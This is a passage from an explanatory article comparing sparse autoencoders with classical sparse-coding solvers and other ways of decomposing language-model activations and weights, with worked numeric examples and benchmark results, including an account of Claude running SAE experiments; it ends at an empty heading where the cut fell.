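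The direct choice of k is part of the method's design, so it would be an advantage even if every method had an equally good implementation. That makes it a real rival to the lottery as an explanation, but the two are not fully separate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a version of the JumpReLU loss with a target L0, which removes most of the inconvenience of tuning a penalty weight. SAELens' guide lists a penalty weight, a warm-up length, a bandwidth and a starting threshold as JumpReLU settings, but no target L0. Users of SAELens, the most downloaded library, therefore had to tune the penalty weight even though the paper had already offered a way to avoid it.

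SAELens users can now train JumpReLU SAEs with a recipe that responds to the penalty weight and, in the one comparison available, does better than BatchTopK at high L0. If people avoided JumpReLU because of the old recipe and its settings, more of those who train their own SAEs should now use it, but if they mainly want to set L0 directly, most will stay with BatchTopK. In April 2026 the maintainers still called JumpReLU the trickier of the two.

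## Why were classical sparse-coding solvers rarely used?

Signal-processing researchers were solving the SAE's problem, which they call sparse coding, long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Their best-known solvers date from 1993 to 2010 and are iterative, recomputing after each step the part of the input they have not yet reconstructed. An SAE's encoder instead computes the sparse code in one pass, with a single matrix multiplication.

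Until 2025, people who trained SAEs rarely used classical sparse-coding solvers. One possible reason is that libraries lacked code for them. But the solvers are also slower, and researchers who tried them on language models often got disappointing results.

### Picking one direction at a time

Take three directions in a plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and d₃ = (0, 1), and the input

x = 1·d₁ + 2·d₂ = (2.2, 1.6)

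The simplest one-pass encoder takes the dot product of x with each direction, which gives 2.2, 2.6 and 1.6. With k = 2, it keeps 2.2 for d₁ and 2.6 for d₂. Both are too high because the two directions overlap, so each dot product includes part of the other direction's contribution. The rebuilt vector is (3.76, 2.08), which is 1.63 away from x.

Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, subtracts each direction's contribution before it looks for the next:

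1. The dot products with x are 2.2, 2.6 and 1.6, so it picks d₂ with a strength of 2.6. Subtracting 2.6·d₂ leaves (0.64, −0.48).
2. The dot products with this remainder are 0.64, 0 and −0.48, so it picks d₁ with a strength of 0.64. That leaves (0, −0.48).

After two steps the error is 0.48. Matching pursuit set d₂ too high at the start, and to begin correcting this it would have to pick d₂ again with a negative strength. But the classical version picks the direction with the largest absolute dot product, which is d₃ (−0.48) rather than d₂ (−0.38). A third step would therefore give d₃ a strength of −0.48. The reconstruction would then be perfect, but the code would contain a direction that isn't in the input.

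Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), also from 1993, refits the strengths of all the chosen directions together by least squares after each pick. Once it has picked d₂ and d₁, the best strengths are 2 and 1, and the error is zero.

This success owes something to luck, since 2.2·d₁ + 1.6·d₃ also rebuilds x exactly with two directions. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, give a standard condition under which OMP is sure to find the right code. If μ is the largest overlap between any two directions, the number of active latents k must satisfy

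k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

In the example μ is 0.8, so the guarantee covers only one active latent. With 16,384 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, μ can't be lower than about 0.019, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active latents even for the best possible dictionary. SAE researchers usually want more than 26, and the directions in their dictionaries overlap far more than in the best case. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that a classical solver will find the right latents in a language model.

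### Adjusting all the latents at once

ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, starts with every latent at zero and adjusts them all together. For activations that can't be negative, it repeats one update:

z ← ReLU(z + ηDᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ)

The inner brackets contain the part of the input that the current code does not reconstruct. Multiplying this by Dᵀ measures how much of it each direction could account for. η is the step size, and λ is the weight of an L1 penalty.

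With η = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the first step in the example gives 1.0, 1.2 and 0.7, with all three latents active. Later steps slowly move the weight from d₃ to the other two. The third latent reaches zero at step 31, and the code settles at 0.875 for d₁ and 1.875 for d₂. ISTA finds the right pair, but both strengths are 0.125 too low, the same shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in a ReLU SAE. FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009, adds momentum so that each step builds on the previous ones. It switches off the third latent after about 13 steps.

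| Method | Strength of d₁ | Strength of d₂ | Strength of d₃ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct code | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| One pass, two largest | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0 | 1.63 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 0.64 | 2.6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| OMP, two steps | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ISTA or FISTA, run until it settles | 0.875 | 1.875 | 0 | 0.22 |

Starting from z = 0, ISTA's first step computes ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ), which is a ReLU SAE's encoder with ηDᵀ as its weight matrix and −ηλ as its bias. An ordinary SAE therefore runs one step of a procedure that normally takes dozens, although training can find a better matrix and bias than ISTA would use.

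Gregor and LeCun turned this similarity into a method, LISTA (learned ISTA), in 2010. They trained the matrices inside a small, fixed number of steps to give nearly the same code as many ordinary steps. Their dictionary was already fixed, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary and encoder together.

### Learning the dictionary with K-SVD

The solvers above all need a dictionary to work with. K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein published in 2006, learns one by alternating between two stages. It first encodes all the data with a solver such as matching pursuit. Then it goes through the directions one at a time, and for each direction it

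1. collects the inputs that use the direction,
2. subtracts what all the other directions contribute to those inputs, and
3. replaces the direction with the one that best fits the leftovers, and updates its strengths.

The third step of K-SVD uses a singular value decomposition, which finds the single best direction for a set of vectors. Suppose two inputs use the direction (1, 0), and their leftovers are (3, 4) and (6, 8). With that direction, the best strengths are 3 and 6, and the squared error is 16 + 64 = 80. K-SVD switches to (0.6, 0.8) with strengths of 5 and 10, which reduces the error to zero. Gradient descent would need many small updates to reach the same result.

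Each update uses the results of the one before, which makes the original algorithm hard to spread over many processors.

### The amortisation gap

Statisticians call the SAE's approach amortised inference, because a long training run produces an encoder that then needs little compute for each input. The amortisation gap is the difference between the code the encoder returns and the best sparse code. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this gap is zero only if the encoder is flexible and well trained enough to return an optimal code for every activation vector.

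O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that a one-pass encoder can't close the gap for all inputs when two or more features can be active at once. In the plane example, a trained encoder could use the rows (1, −0.75) for d₁ and (0, 1.25) for d₂ instead of the dictionary directions. It would then output exactly 1 and 2 for x, and the correct values for every mixture of d₁ and d₂. But if the input is d₃ alone, the row for d₂ gives 1.25 although d₂ is absent. No set of rows works for every pair of directions.

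In practice, the size of the gap matters more than its existence. O'Neill and colleagues measured it on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions and three features active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding recovered the true strengths over 10% better than the one-pass SAE by a correlation score, and the true directions about 10% better. Sparse coding did better in nearly every setting they tried.

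They then trained three encoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens and 16,896 latents. One was a small neural network with one hidden layer, and another was the locally competitive algorithm, an iterative solver that they ran for 100 steps on each batch. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 latents per method, and a second copy used that explanation to guess which texts would activate the latent.

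| Encoder | Normalised error | L0 | Dead latents | Median explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass (ReLU with L1) | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| One hidden layer | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Iterative solver, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The iterative solver's latents were no easier to explain than the ordinary SAE's. Its higher error is hard to interpret because the solver used about half as many active latents, and that count ignores many tiny activations. O'Neill and colleagues say they hadn't optimised the solver for a job of this size and blame its training for the low score. This is plausible, but it means their evidence for the solver comes from synthetic data.

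The network with a hidden layer did better on all the measures except dead latents, and it took much less computation than 100 steps. None of the designs in SAELens' training guide has such an encoder, so users would have to write their own. The result isn't conclusive, because the explanations were based on each latent's ten strongest activations and the only SAE in the comparison used the old L1 design. Still, the hidden-layer encoder is a better example of a promising idea without library code than most of the classical solvers.

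The one-pass encoder was also a deliberate choice. O'Neill and colleagues attribute it to Bricken and colleagues' worry that a stronger encoder might find features the language model doesn't use. The model's next layer starts by applying a linear map to the vector, so a feature that only a long search can detect may not affect that layer. O'Neill and colleagues argue that such a simple encoder is too restrictive, because the vector is the product of many layers of computation.

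*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) suggests that poor encoding may be one reason SAEs don't find the same features in different models. It doesn't establish which solvers could handle the tens of millions of latents in the largest SAEs.

### Matching pursuit inside an SAE

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) built MP-SAE, an SAE that encodes with matching pursuit instead of an encoder matrix. At each step it picks the latent whose dictionary direction has the largest dot product with what remains of the input, then subtracts that direction's contribution. Gradient descent through all the steps trains the dictionary.

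They chose matching pursuit because concepts can be hierarchical. Earlier research suggested that language models represent a general concept and its special cases in perpendicular directions, while special cases of the same concept may overlap. After matching pursuit subtracts the general concept, the remainder is perpendicular to it, and the next step searches that remainder for the special case.

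One test used artificial data with 20 concepts, made up of 11 parents and 9 children that belonged to three of those parents. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs mixed the children with their parents. Matryoshka SAEs kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. Only MP-SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relations when siblings overlapped little or moderately, and it also began to fail at high overlap.

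On four vision models, MP-SAE reconstructed activations better than the other SAEs at the same L0. Users can also choose the number of steps after training. Extra steps never increase the error, whereas TopK SAEs often get worse when users raise k. Costa and colleagues had preliminary results on language models but focused on vision, and they write that their goal was not a "superior" architecture.

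The researchers who trained SAEs with matching pursuit chose the plain version over orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP), which refits the coefficients of all selected latents after each pick. Plain matching pursuit guarantees only that each residual is perpendicular to the latest pick, but in their trained SAEs it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too. OMP's refit would therefore have had little to correct, and it takes more computation with every latent added. That seems the best explanation for why OMP was rarely used in SAEs.

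### The test on Gemma 2

MP-SAE was soon available in library code. The vision library Overcomplete includes it, and Overcomplete's main author, Fel, helped develop the method. SAELens added an MP-SAE trainer in late 2025. Chanin, a SAELens maintainer, then trained MP-SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 32,000 latents and 300 million tokens, and compared them with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0s of about 85 and 265.

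The MP-SAEs had the best reconstruction at both levels, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the worst. But on a collection of more than 140 probing datasets, every MP-SAE scored notably lower than the others, whether the probe used one latent or 16. The MP-SAEs also did much worse on SAEBench's test for absorption, a problem that their treatment of hierarchy was supposed to help with.

Chanin thinks the flexible encoder probably makes absorption easier. In the earlier "Lily" example, the dictionary could have one direction for female words and another along the sum of the female-words and name directions. Their dot products with the activation would be 1 and 1.41. Matching pursuit would pick the second, which leaves no remainder, so the female-words latent would never fire. A one-pass encoder has to learn to keep that latent from firing on "Lily", whereas matching pursuit does so automatically.

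This doesn't contradict the results of Costa and colleagues, who used a tiny artificial hierarchy with as many concepts as they expected the SAE to find. Chanin's comparison covers one layer of one model and, as he says, isn't a rigorous analysis. He also says the absorption test might not suit MP-SAEs, though he couldn't think of a reason why it wouldn't. He uploaded all seven SAEs to Hugging Face under chanind, in *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*.

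*SynthSAEBench* gives a second reason to distrust the good reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the dimension of their synthetic activations from 1,536 to 256, which forces the same 16,384 features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other SAEs explained less of the variance, while MP-SAEs explained more but their latents matched the true features less well. A solver that keeps searching the remainder can find directions that happen to fit it even if they are not in the input, as the extra step in the plane example did when it gave d₃ a strength of −0.48.

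### What matching pursuit costs

Without a limit on encoder steps, an MP-SAE can take more than 100 hours to train on an H100, compared with about two hours for a similar one-pass SAE. Chanin capped the encoder at 300 steps for the lower L0 and 400 for the higher one, which cut training to about 24 hours. Fixing the number of steps at the desired L0 made training more than three times faster again and slightly improved reconstruction.

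Part of the reason is hardware, as in Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery". Graphics cards do many calculations at once, but each step of matching pursuit depends on the result of the previous one. Matching pursuit also needs more arithmetic. In SAELens' version, each step recalculated every dot product, which took as much computation as a full pass through an ordinary encoder.

The settings also need some care. The encoder stops when the remainder is shorter than a threshold, which SAELens' sample code sets to 0.1. According to the text below the sample, a suitable value may be 10 or even 50, because the threshold isn't scaled to the length of the activations. Chanin used 50 and 30. A user who copies the sample would probably never reach the threshold and would run up to the cap of 500 steps on many inputs. The default bandwidth for JumpReLU had caused trouble in the same way.

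This slowness also limits how well researchers can evaluate MP-SAEs. Chanin tried to run SCR and TPP, the two SAEBench tests that zero out selected latents, but gave up because they took too long. The tests seem to be designed for methods that encode quickly, as a one-pass SAE does. Someone could probably adapt them, but until then iterative methods will lack results that competing methods have. The missing results may not matter much in this case, because these two metrics are so unreliable.

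Weak results on language models seem the best explanation for why matching pursuit was rarely used. Even if training took no compute, few people would want an SAE with worse probing scores and more absorption. Code was available, since two libraries include the method, though the maintainers of one advise against it as a first choice for practical work.

### K-SVD in minutes

Valentin and colleagues tackled the cost of K-SVD directly. Earlier implementations had handled data with hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples, far less than a language model needs. Their version, DB-KSVD, gets much of its speed from a trick that avoids recalculating dot products. When matching pursuit subtracts a direction, the dot products with all the others change by a known amount, their overlap with that direction times its strength. In the plane example, the overlaps of d₂ with the three directions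 are 0.6, 1 and 0.8, so the dot products after the first step are

(2.2, 2.6, 1.6) − 2.6 × (0.6, 1, 0.8) = (0.64, 0, −0.48)

The solver gets the same numbers as before without using the remainder. It calculates a table of all the overlaps once, and each later step only looks up a column and subtracts it.

The second stage of K-SVD also needed changes. DB-KSVD updates a batch of directions at once, one on each processor core, and then shares the results. This is not exactly the original algorithm, but Valentin and colleagues found that it converged about as well.

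With 4,096 latents and 20 active per input, a full run on 2.6 million activation vectors from Gemma 2 2B took about eight minutes. The ordinary algorithm was estimated to take over 30 days. But raising the number of active latents from 40 to 80 made each batch 20 to 30 times slower at this width, depending on the machine.

DB-KSVD beat the ReLU SAEs on nearly all of the six SAEBench metrics tested and was generally competitive with newer variants, including Matryoshka. The exception was automated interpretability, where it did worse, possibly because many of its directions were almost identical. Adding Matryoshka-style nested groups made the directions more distinct and improved interpretability and absorption, but slightly worsened loss recovered and SCR.

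Valentin and colleagues suggest that two such different methods score alike because both are close to the best possible result. The metrics may also be unable to tell them apart, since several don't reliably distinguish even between SAE designs. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained for SAEBench used 500 million tokens, about 190 times as much data as Valentin and colleagues used. For a very large language model, where collecting activations is the main expense, needing less data could matter more than a small difference in scores.

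The overlap table might also speed up MP-SAEs. With 32,768 latents, it has about a billion entries and takes about 4 gigabytes. An SAE's dictionary changes after every training step, so the code would have to rebuild the table each time. For batches of 4,096 vectors, rebuilding it takes about as much arithmetic as eight ordinary encoding passes, and one more pass gives the starting dot products. Encoding with an L0 of 85 would then take about nine passes instead of 85, not counting memory traffic or the backward pass. After training, the dictionary is fixed and the code needs to build the table only once, so benchmarks such as SCR should become practical. Valentin and colleagues did run SCR on their dictionaries. But the table grows with the square of the number of latents, and for 16 million latents it would take about a petabyte.

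The SAELens maintainers say they would welcome faster matching pursuit code, so engineering still limits its use, even if it isn't the main limit.

Missing code is a more convincing explanation for K-SVD than for any other solver. When researchers took up SAEs in 2023, the algorithm was far too slow, and nobody had written code that fixed this. Since 2025 that code has existed, but as a separate package in Julia, which the SAE libraries don't use. Valentin and colleagues admit that their method is harder to implement than an SAE. Its scores are similar to those of methods that researchers can already train with a few lines of Python, so few have a reason to switch.

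### A dictionary made of stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, skip the training of a dictionary and fill it with real activation vectors. The procedure goes through the data and

1. decomposes each new activation with matching pursuit, using the dictionary so far,
2. measures the reconstruction error, and
3. adds the activation to the dictionary, scaled to length one, if the error is above a chosen threshold.

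The threshold decides how large the dictionary becomes. Each entry is labeled with the text and token that produced it, so a user can start interpreting a latent without searching for examples. The labels can mislead, though. In a dictionary for Llama 3.1 70B, one entry came from the token "a" but responded most strongly to offers of help with homework.

ITDA needs about 1% of the data and time that an SAE does. On GPT-2 Small, each dictionary took about eight minutes, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. Leask and colleagues used 1 million activations to build dictionaries for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B on a consumer graphics card. They lacked the resources to run SAEBench on models of that size, so the evidence that these dictionaries work consists of hand-picked examples.

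On the small Pythia models, ITDA recovered more of the language model's loss than ReLU SAEs but less than TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, it was substantially worse than SAEs. Leask and colleagues suggest it for cases where SAEs would take too much compute, such as very large models or many checkpoints of one model, but don't recommend it as a general replacement. They also warn that SAEBench's interpretability scores may not be valid for methods other than SAEs.

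The method did better at comparing models. Each dictionary entry is a piece of text, so researchers can compare two models by counting the entries their dictionaries share. Leask and colleagues used this to match layers between copies of GPT-2 trained from different random weights. They matched 88% of layers correctly in the small version and 89% in the medium one, compared with 69% and 61% for CKA, a standard similarity measure.

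ITDA has public code and takes very little compute, so the most likely reason few people use it in place of SAEs is its weak reconstruction.

### Claude and the 2010 paper

LISTA returned in March 2026, when Chanin asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, to improve SAEs on the standard *SynthSAEBench* data and let it run experiments in a loop. Overnight, the F1 score rose from 0.88, the best SAE result in the paper, to 0.95. A day later, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, the score reached 0.97, the same as classifiers trained with the correct answers. The match between the SAE's directions and the true ones rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

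Several changes contributed, including a k that starts high and falls during training. Some were options in Chanin's own code or ideas he had suggested. But he had never heard of LISTA. Claude found Gregor and LeCun's paper on it online without being told to look for it, and turned the method into an encoder for a Matryoshka SAE, which improved performance by a few percentage points.

Claude's version makes one encoder pass, reconstructs the input, sends the reconstruction error through the same encoder matrix, and adds 0.3 times the result to the first estimate. In the plane example, with dictionary directions as the encoder's rows, this correction lowers d₁ from 2.2 to 1.73, d₂ from 2.6 to 2.20, and the error from 1.63 to 0.87. The correction takes far less compute than 85 steps of matching pursuit.

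With more than three corrections, or with separate matrices for each step, the SAEs explained more variance but matched the true features less well, even though more corrections should bring the code closer to the optimum. MP-SAEs failed in the same way, which suggests that a small amortisation gap may help an SAE, because an encoder with a limited search can't exploit accidental overlaps.

Another researcher who set Claude agents the same task got an F1 score of 0.989 with a different refinement. After the ordinary pass, the code switches off each active latent whose removal wouldn't hurt the reconstruction. This step requires no retraining, so it would be easy to test on existing SAEs for language models, but the researcher hadn't yet done so.

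Chanin's results with LISTA on language models are inconclusive. A correction weight of 0.3 seems to break the SAEs, and with lower weights he couldn't distinguish any improvement from the noise in SAEBench. The gains on synthetic data may also be partly a product of the automated search. One commenter warned that an automated researcher tries so many ideas against the same test that some will do well by chance, and Chanin agreed that this had probably happened.

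The same commenter disputed that SAE researchers had overlooked the classical methods. He said they were well known in 2024, and that his team had used FISTA and had considered replacing the encoder with a solver after training to recover more of the loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also used an iterative solver that year, to compare dictionaries without their encoders. In both cases the researchers applied the solver to an existing dictionary. Chanin found it strange that nothing from classical dictionary learning had beaten SAEs. The commenter thought that attention had moved from single-layer SAEs to cross-layer transcoders.

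Compute explains the rare use of ISTA and FISTA better than missing code does. The update takes a few lines, and at least one team had FISTA running. But these solvers take dozens of steps per input, which is a lot of compute for researchers who want to encode billions of tokens, and O'Neill and colleagues found no gain in interpretability from 100 steps of a similar solver.

LISTA takes little compute and is easy to code, so neither compute nor coding effort explains its absence. The account from Chanin, who maintains the most downloaded SAE library, suggests a gap in knowledge between two fields, at least in his case. So far, the evidence that LISTA would have helped comes only from synthetic data.

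## What became of decompositions that are not sparse autoencoders?

Classical solvers produce the same kind of result as an SAE. Other methods, listed roughly from most to least similar to an SAE, drop the sparsity, predict a different vector, decompose the weights instead of the activations, or describe an activation in words. The later ones can reuse hardly any of an SAE library's code.

### PCA and ICA

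Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose strengths are as statistically independent as possible. In their standard forms, both find at most as many directions as the vector has dimensions, which is too few for features in superposition.

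Standard statistics packages include both methods, so researchers didn't have to write training code. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues used both as baselines in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the first papers on SAEs for language models. They trained SAEs with twice as many latents as dimensions and the usual L1 penalty, and gave 150 directions from each method an automated interpretability score.

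In the early layers, the SAE latents scored far above the PCA and ICA directions, but the lead shrank with depth. In layer 4, ICA did about as well as the SAE, and in the final layer the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives. Because ICA converges slowly, Cunningham and colleagues ran it on only about 4 million residual-stream vectors, while they gave PCA as much data as the SAEs.

A second test compared SAEs with PCA on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a shop and Alice gives a snack to someone. The model should answer "Bob". The researchers ran the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", saved the activations, and copied them into the original run a few directions at a time. They had to change fewer SAE latents than PCA components, and by smaller amounts, to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. This advantage disappeared when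 they trained the SAE without its sparsity penalty, so the SAE's larger number of directions can't explain it alone.

This is good evidence that PCA fell out of use because it did worse. The evidence against ICA is weaker because it comes from automated scores, and ICA scored equally well in one layer despite its disadvantage.

Before SAEs became popular, Bricken and colleagues tried several classic dictionary-learning methods but had trouble with overfitting. They chose the SAE partly because it scales easily to very large datasets.

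### Matrix factorisation

Put the activation vectors of many tokens side by side to form a matrix A. Matrix factorisation approximates it as a product,

A ≈ ZY

where the columns of Z are directions and each column of Y holds the strengths for one token. An SAE does this too, with an encoder that computes Y. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) has no encoder and requires every entry of Z and Y to be zero or more. Since nothing can cancel, it tends to find parts that add up, such as the eyes and noses in pictures of faces.

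Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) can't be applied directly to language model activations, because they are often negative and a product of non-negative matrices can't contain negative numbers. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), preprocessing the activations to make NMF usable may distort their structure. Researchers have therefore mostly used semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in one factor, Z, but not in the other, Y.

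Suppose two neurons have activations (2, −1) on the first token, (4, −2) on the second and (0, 3) on the third. Semi-NMF can use the directions (2, −1) and (0, 3). The first direction has strength 1 on the first token and 2 on the second, and the second direction has strength 1 on the third token. These strengths show which tokens produced each direction, so a researcher can start interpreting it straight away.

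Yun and colleagues applied a similar method to the language model BERT in 2021, two years before the first SAE papers discussed here. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) returned to the idea in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applying semi-NMF to the MLP neurons of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their algorithm alternates between updating the directions and updating their coefficients. It keeps only the largest few per cent of entries in each direction, so each direction is a small group of neurons. An SAE instead limits how many latents are active on each token.

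GPT-4o-mini described each direction from the tokens that used it most, and the direction was then tested on five sentences written to fit the description and five neutral ones. More than three quarters of the directions responded more strongly to the sentences that fit. The scores were about as good as those of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs, or better, and higher than those of small SAEs trained on the same data. The labels may explain some of the difference, because the public SAEs kept their existing descriptions from Neuronpedia. A 100-latent SAE is also a weak baseline, since SAEs are meant to have far more latents than dimensions.

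Shafran and colleagues also report that semi-NMF beat the SAEs at steering, which means strengthening a direction to push the model's text towards a concept. For each direction they generated 112 continuations of the words "I think that", with eight samples for each combination of seven strengths and two signs. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each continuation expressed the concept and how fluent it was, and each direction was scored on its best combination of strength and sign.

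The main limit of semi-NMF is scale. Shafran and colleagues used 100 to 400 directions, and the coefficient matrix Y needs a column for every token. With 100 directions and a million tokens, Y has 100 million entries. With 32,768 directions and the 8 billion vectors that Bricken and colleagues used, it would have about 260 trillion entries, or a petabyte at four bytes each. An SAE doesn't have to store this matrix because its encoder can recompute any column. Semi-NMF could also process the data in batches, but somebody would have to build a batched version and test it at scale.

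Shafran and colleagues published their code in June 2025, and Overcomplete offers factorisation methods to vision researchers, so missing code is a poor explanation for why few researchers use semi-NMF. Semi-NMF lacks large comparisons with SAEs, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described comparisons between the two as limited in 2026.

### Supervised baselines

Some of the strongest competitors to SAEs were methods that need no library. To get a difference-of-means direction, a researcher averages the activations on texts that contain a concept and subtracts the average on texts that don't. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the same two sets. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering, SAEs did worse than simple baselines, and no method that edits activations steered better than asking for the concept in the prompt. A later paper reported in response that SAEs can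 outperform simple baselines. Semi-NMF beat difference of means in the steering test by Shafran and colleagues. In the original *SynthSAEBench* comparison, classifiers trained with the correct answers beat every SAE. Anthropic's researchers had described a similar result in June 2024, from a study of GPT-2 Small in which dictionaries built from labelled attributes passed every test and SAEs fell short. Someone who knows which concept to look for has little reason to train an SAE, but supervised methods only find concepts that someone has already thought of and collected examples for, which is why Anthropic's researchers remained more interested in unsupervised ones.

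### Transcoders and crosscoders

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a different vector. It reads the input x of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output y:

- latents: z = the variant's rule applied to E(x − b) + c
- prediction: ŷ = Dz + b′
- loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² plus the usual sparsity and dead-latent terms

Sparse autoencoder code can train transcoders if the data pipeline supplies two vectors for each token instead of one and the loss uses the second as its target. The activation functions, the AuxK term and the logging can stay as they are. EleutherAI's sparsify trains both kinds of model.

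Transcoders make it easier to trace a computation from layer to layer. An SAE on an MLP's output shows what the layer wrote, but the layer's neurons still stand between its input and the SAE's latents. A transcoder replaces those neurons. Suppose a latent in layer 3 is active with strength 5 and writes along (0.6, 0.8), and a latent in layer 7 reads along (1, 0.5). The direct contribution of the first to the second is

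5 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 5

This calculation ignores the scaling that models apply between layers and covers only the direct path. Still, researchers can compute such contributions for thousands of pairs of latents and draw them as a circuit.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed transcoders for this purpose in 2024. Later that year, Anthropic's researchers generalised the idea to crosscoders, which read from several layers and reconstruct the activations of all of them. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

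Cross-layer transcoders require a much bigger change to the code. For a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 2 2B, ordinary transcoders need 26 decoder matrices, while a cross-layer transcoder needs 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351. With 16,384 latents per layer, the decoders alone take about 53 gigabytes, compared with about 4 for ordinary transcoders. The trainer also has to collect activations from every layer at once and probably spread the weights over several GPUs.

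Anthropic did this work for its own models and in March 2025 published circuits it had traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of them, the model chose a rhyme word before writing the line that ended with it. Two months later, participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released *circuit-tracer*, a library that draws such circuits for open models. They built it with Decode Research, which also hosts SAELens. Users can explore the circuits on Neuronpedia.

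### Parameter decomposition

All the methods so far replace some activations with an approximation. Parameter decomposition leaves the network as it is and splits its weights into parts, only a few of which the network should need on any one input. The first such method appeared in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* in January 2025. Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) called it impractical because it took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. The replacement it proposed handled only slightly larger models.

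Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, took the approach to a complete language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method, VPD, works as follows:

1. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, plus a small leftover.
2. A second network looks at each token and gives every simple matrix an importance between 0 and 1.
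3. Training removes unimportant matrices, wholly or partly, and penalizes any change in the language model's output. It chooses some of the removals at random. For others, it searches for the combination that does the most damage.
4. Further penalties keep the importance values low and discourage matrices that are important on many tokens.

The third step discourages decompositions that score well by using a separate part for each sentence. Suppose a decomposition splits a single weight of 2 into a part of size 2 for sentence A, another of size 2 for sentence B, and a leftover of −2 so that the parts sum to the original weight. On sentence A, only the first part is marked as important, and that part alone gives the correct output. But the output must also be correct when some unimportant parts stay in. If B's part stays and the leftover is removed, the weight becomes 4 and the output is wrong.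 Training therefore favours one part of size 2 that serves both sentences.

The results fit this reasoning. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave VPD between half and four times its normal number of parts, 6,500 to 7,000 of them were used each time. Transcoders used nearly all the latents available, and tests showed that many of the extra ones were splits of existing features. VPD also handles attention layers, which are hard for SAE-style methods when several attention heads share one computation.

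On average, the model needed 205 parts per token, out of about 10,000 in use. Keeping every part with an importance above zero and removing the others raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. By that measure, the stripped-down model was about as good as the original model had been 12% of the way through training. The decomposition withstood a short search for damaging removals, but after 160 search steps the output had almost nothing in common with the original model's. Bushnaq and colleagues think some vulnerability is unavoidable, but that they can reduce it a good deal.

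The researchers also edited the model by hand, changing one part so that emoticons would end in a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a task that suited their method.

An SAE trainer is of little help with this. VPD can't train on recorded activations, because it has to run the language model with altered weights at every training step and send gradients back through it, with extra passes for the search. The researchers wrote their own library, *param-decomp*, and released it with the paper. They borrowed ideas from SAEs, such as p-annealing for the penalty on importance values. Bussmann, one of the researchers, helped invent BatchTopK, and the transcoders they used for comparison were BatchTopK models.

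### Did reusable code make the difference?

Transcoders spread faster than parameter decomposition, as the hardware lottery would predict. Shared code includes trainers for transcoders, there is a library for drawing circuits with them, and researchers developing rival methods train them as baselines. Fifteen months after its first paper, parameter decomposition had been applied to only one language model, a small one, and its best-known papers came mostly from the same few researchers.

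But the two methods also differed in how well they worked. The first version of parameter decomposition was impractical by its developers' own account, so a good trainer for it in SAELens in early 2025 would still not have let people decompose a language model. Even VPD's advantage over transcoders is uncertain. It needed fewer active parts for the same loss when each method was trained on its standard objective, but not when all were trained on the same one. VPD did hold up better when the test differed from the training objective. Its parts were about as coherent as the latents of ordinary transcoders, as measured by whether a language model could spot the odd one out among sample texts.

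Anthropic adopted transcoders, scaled them up and published striking examples from its own models. Goodfire, which supports parameter decomposition, is a much smaller company. Transcoders also had a head start of about half a year.

Two comparisons among transcoders help separate these causes. The early transcoder code in dictionary_learning attracted little interest. Cross-layer transcoders reuse less SAE code than ordinary ones and need far more memory, but they drew a great deal of attention after Anthropic traced circuits with them. In both cases, a demonstration by a well-known group seems to have mattered more than how easily people could adapt a trainer. The shared code probably helped later, when other groups wanted their own transcoders.

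### Natural-language autoencoders

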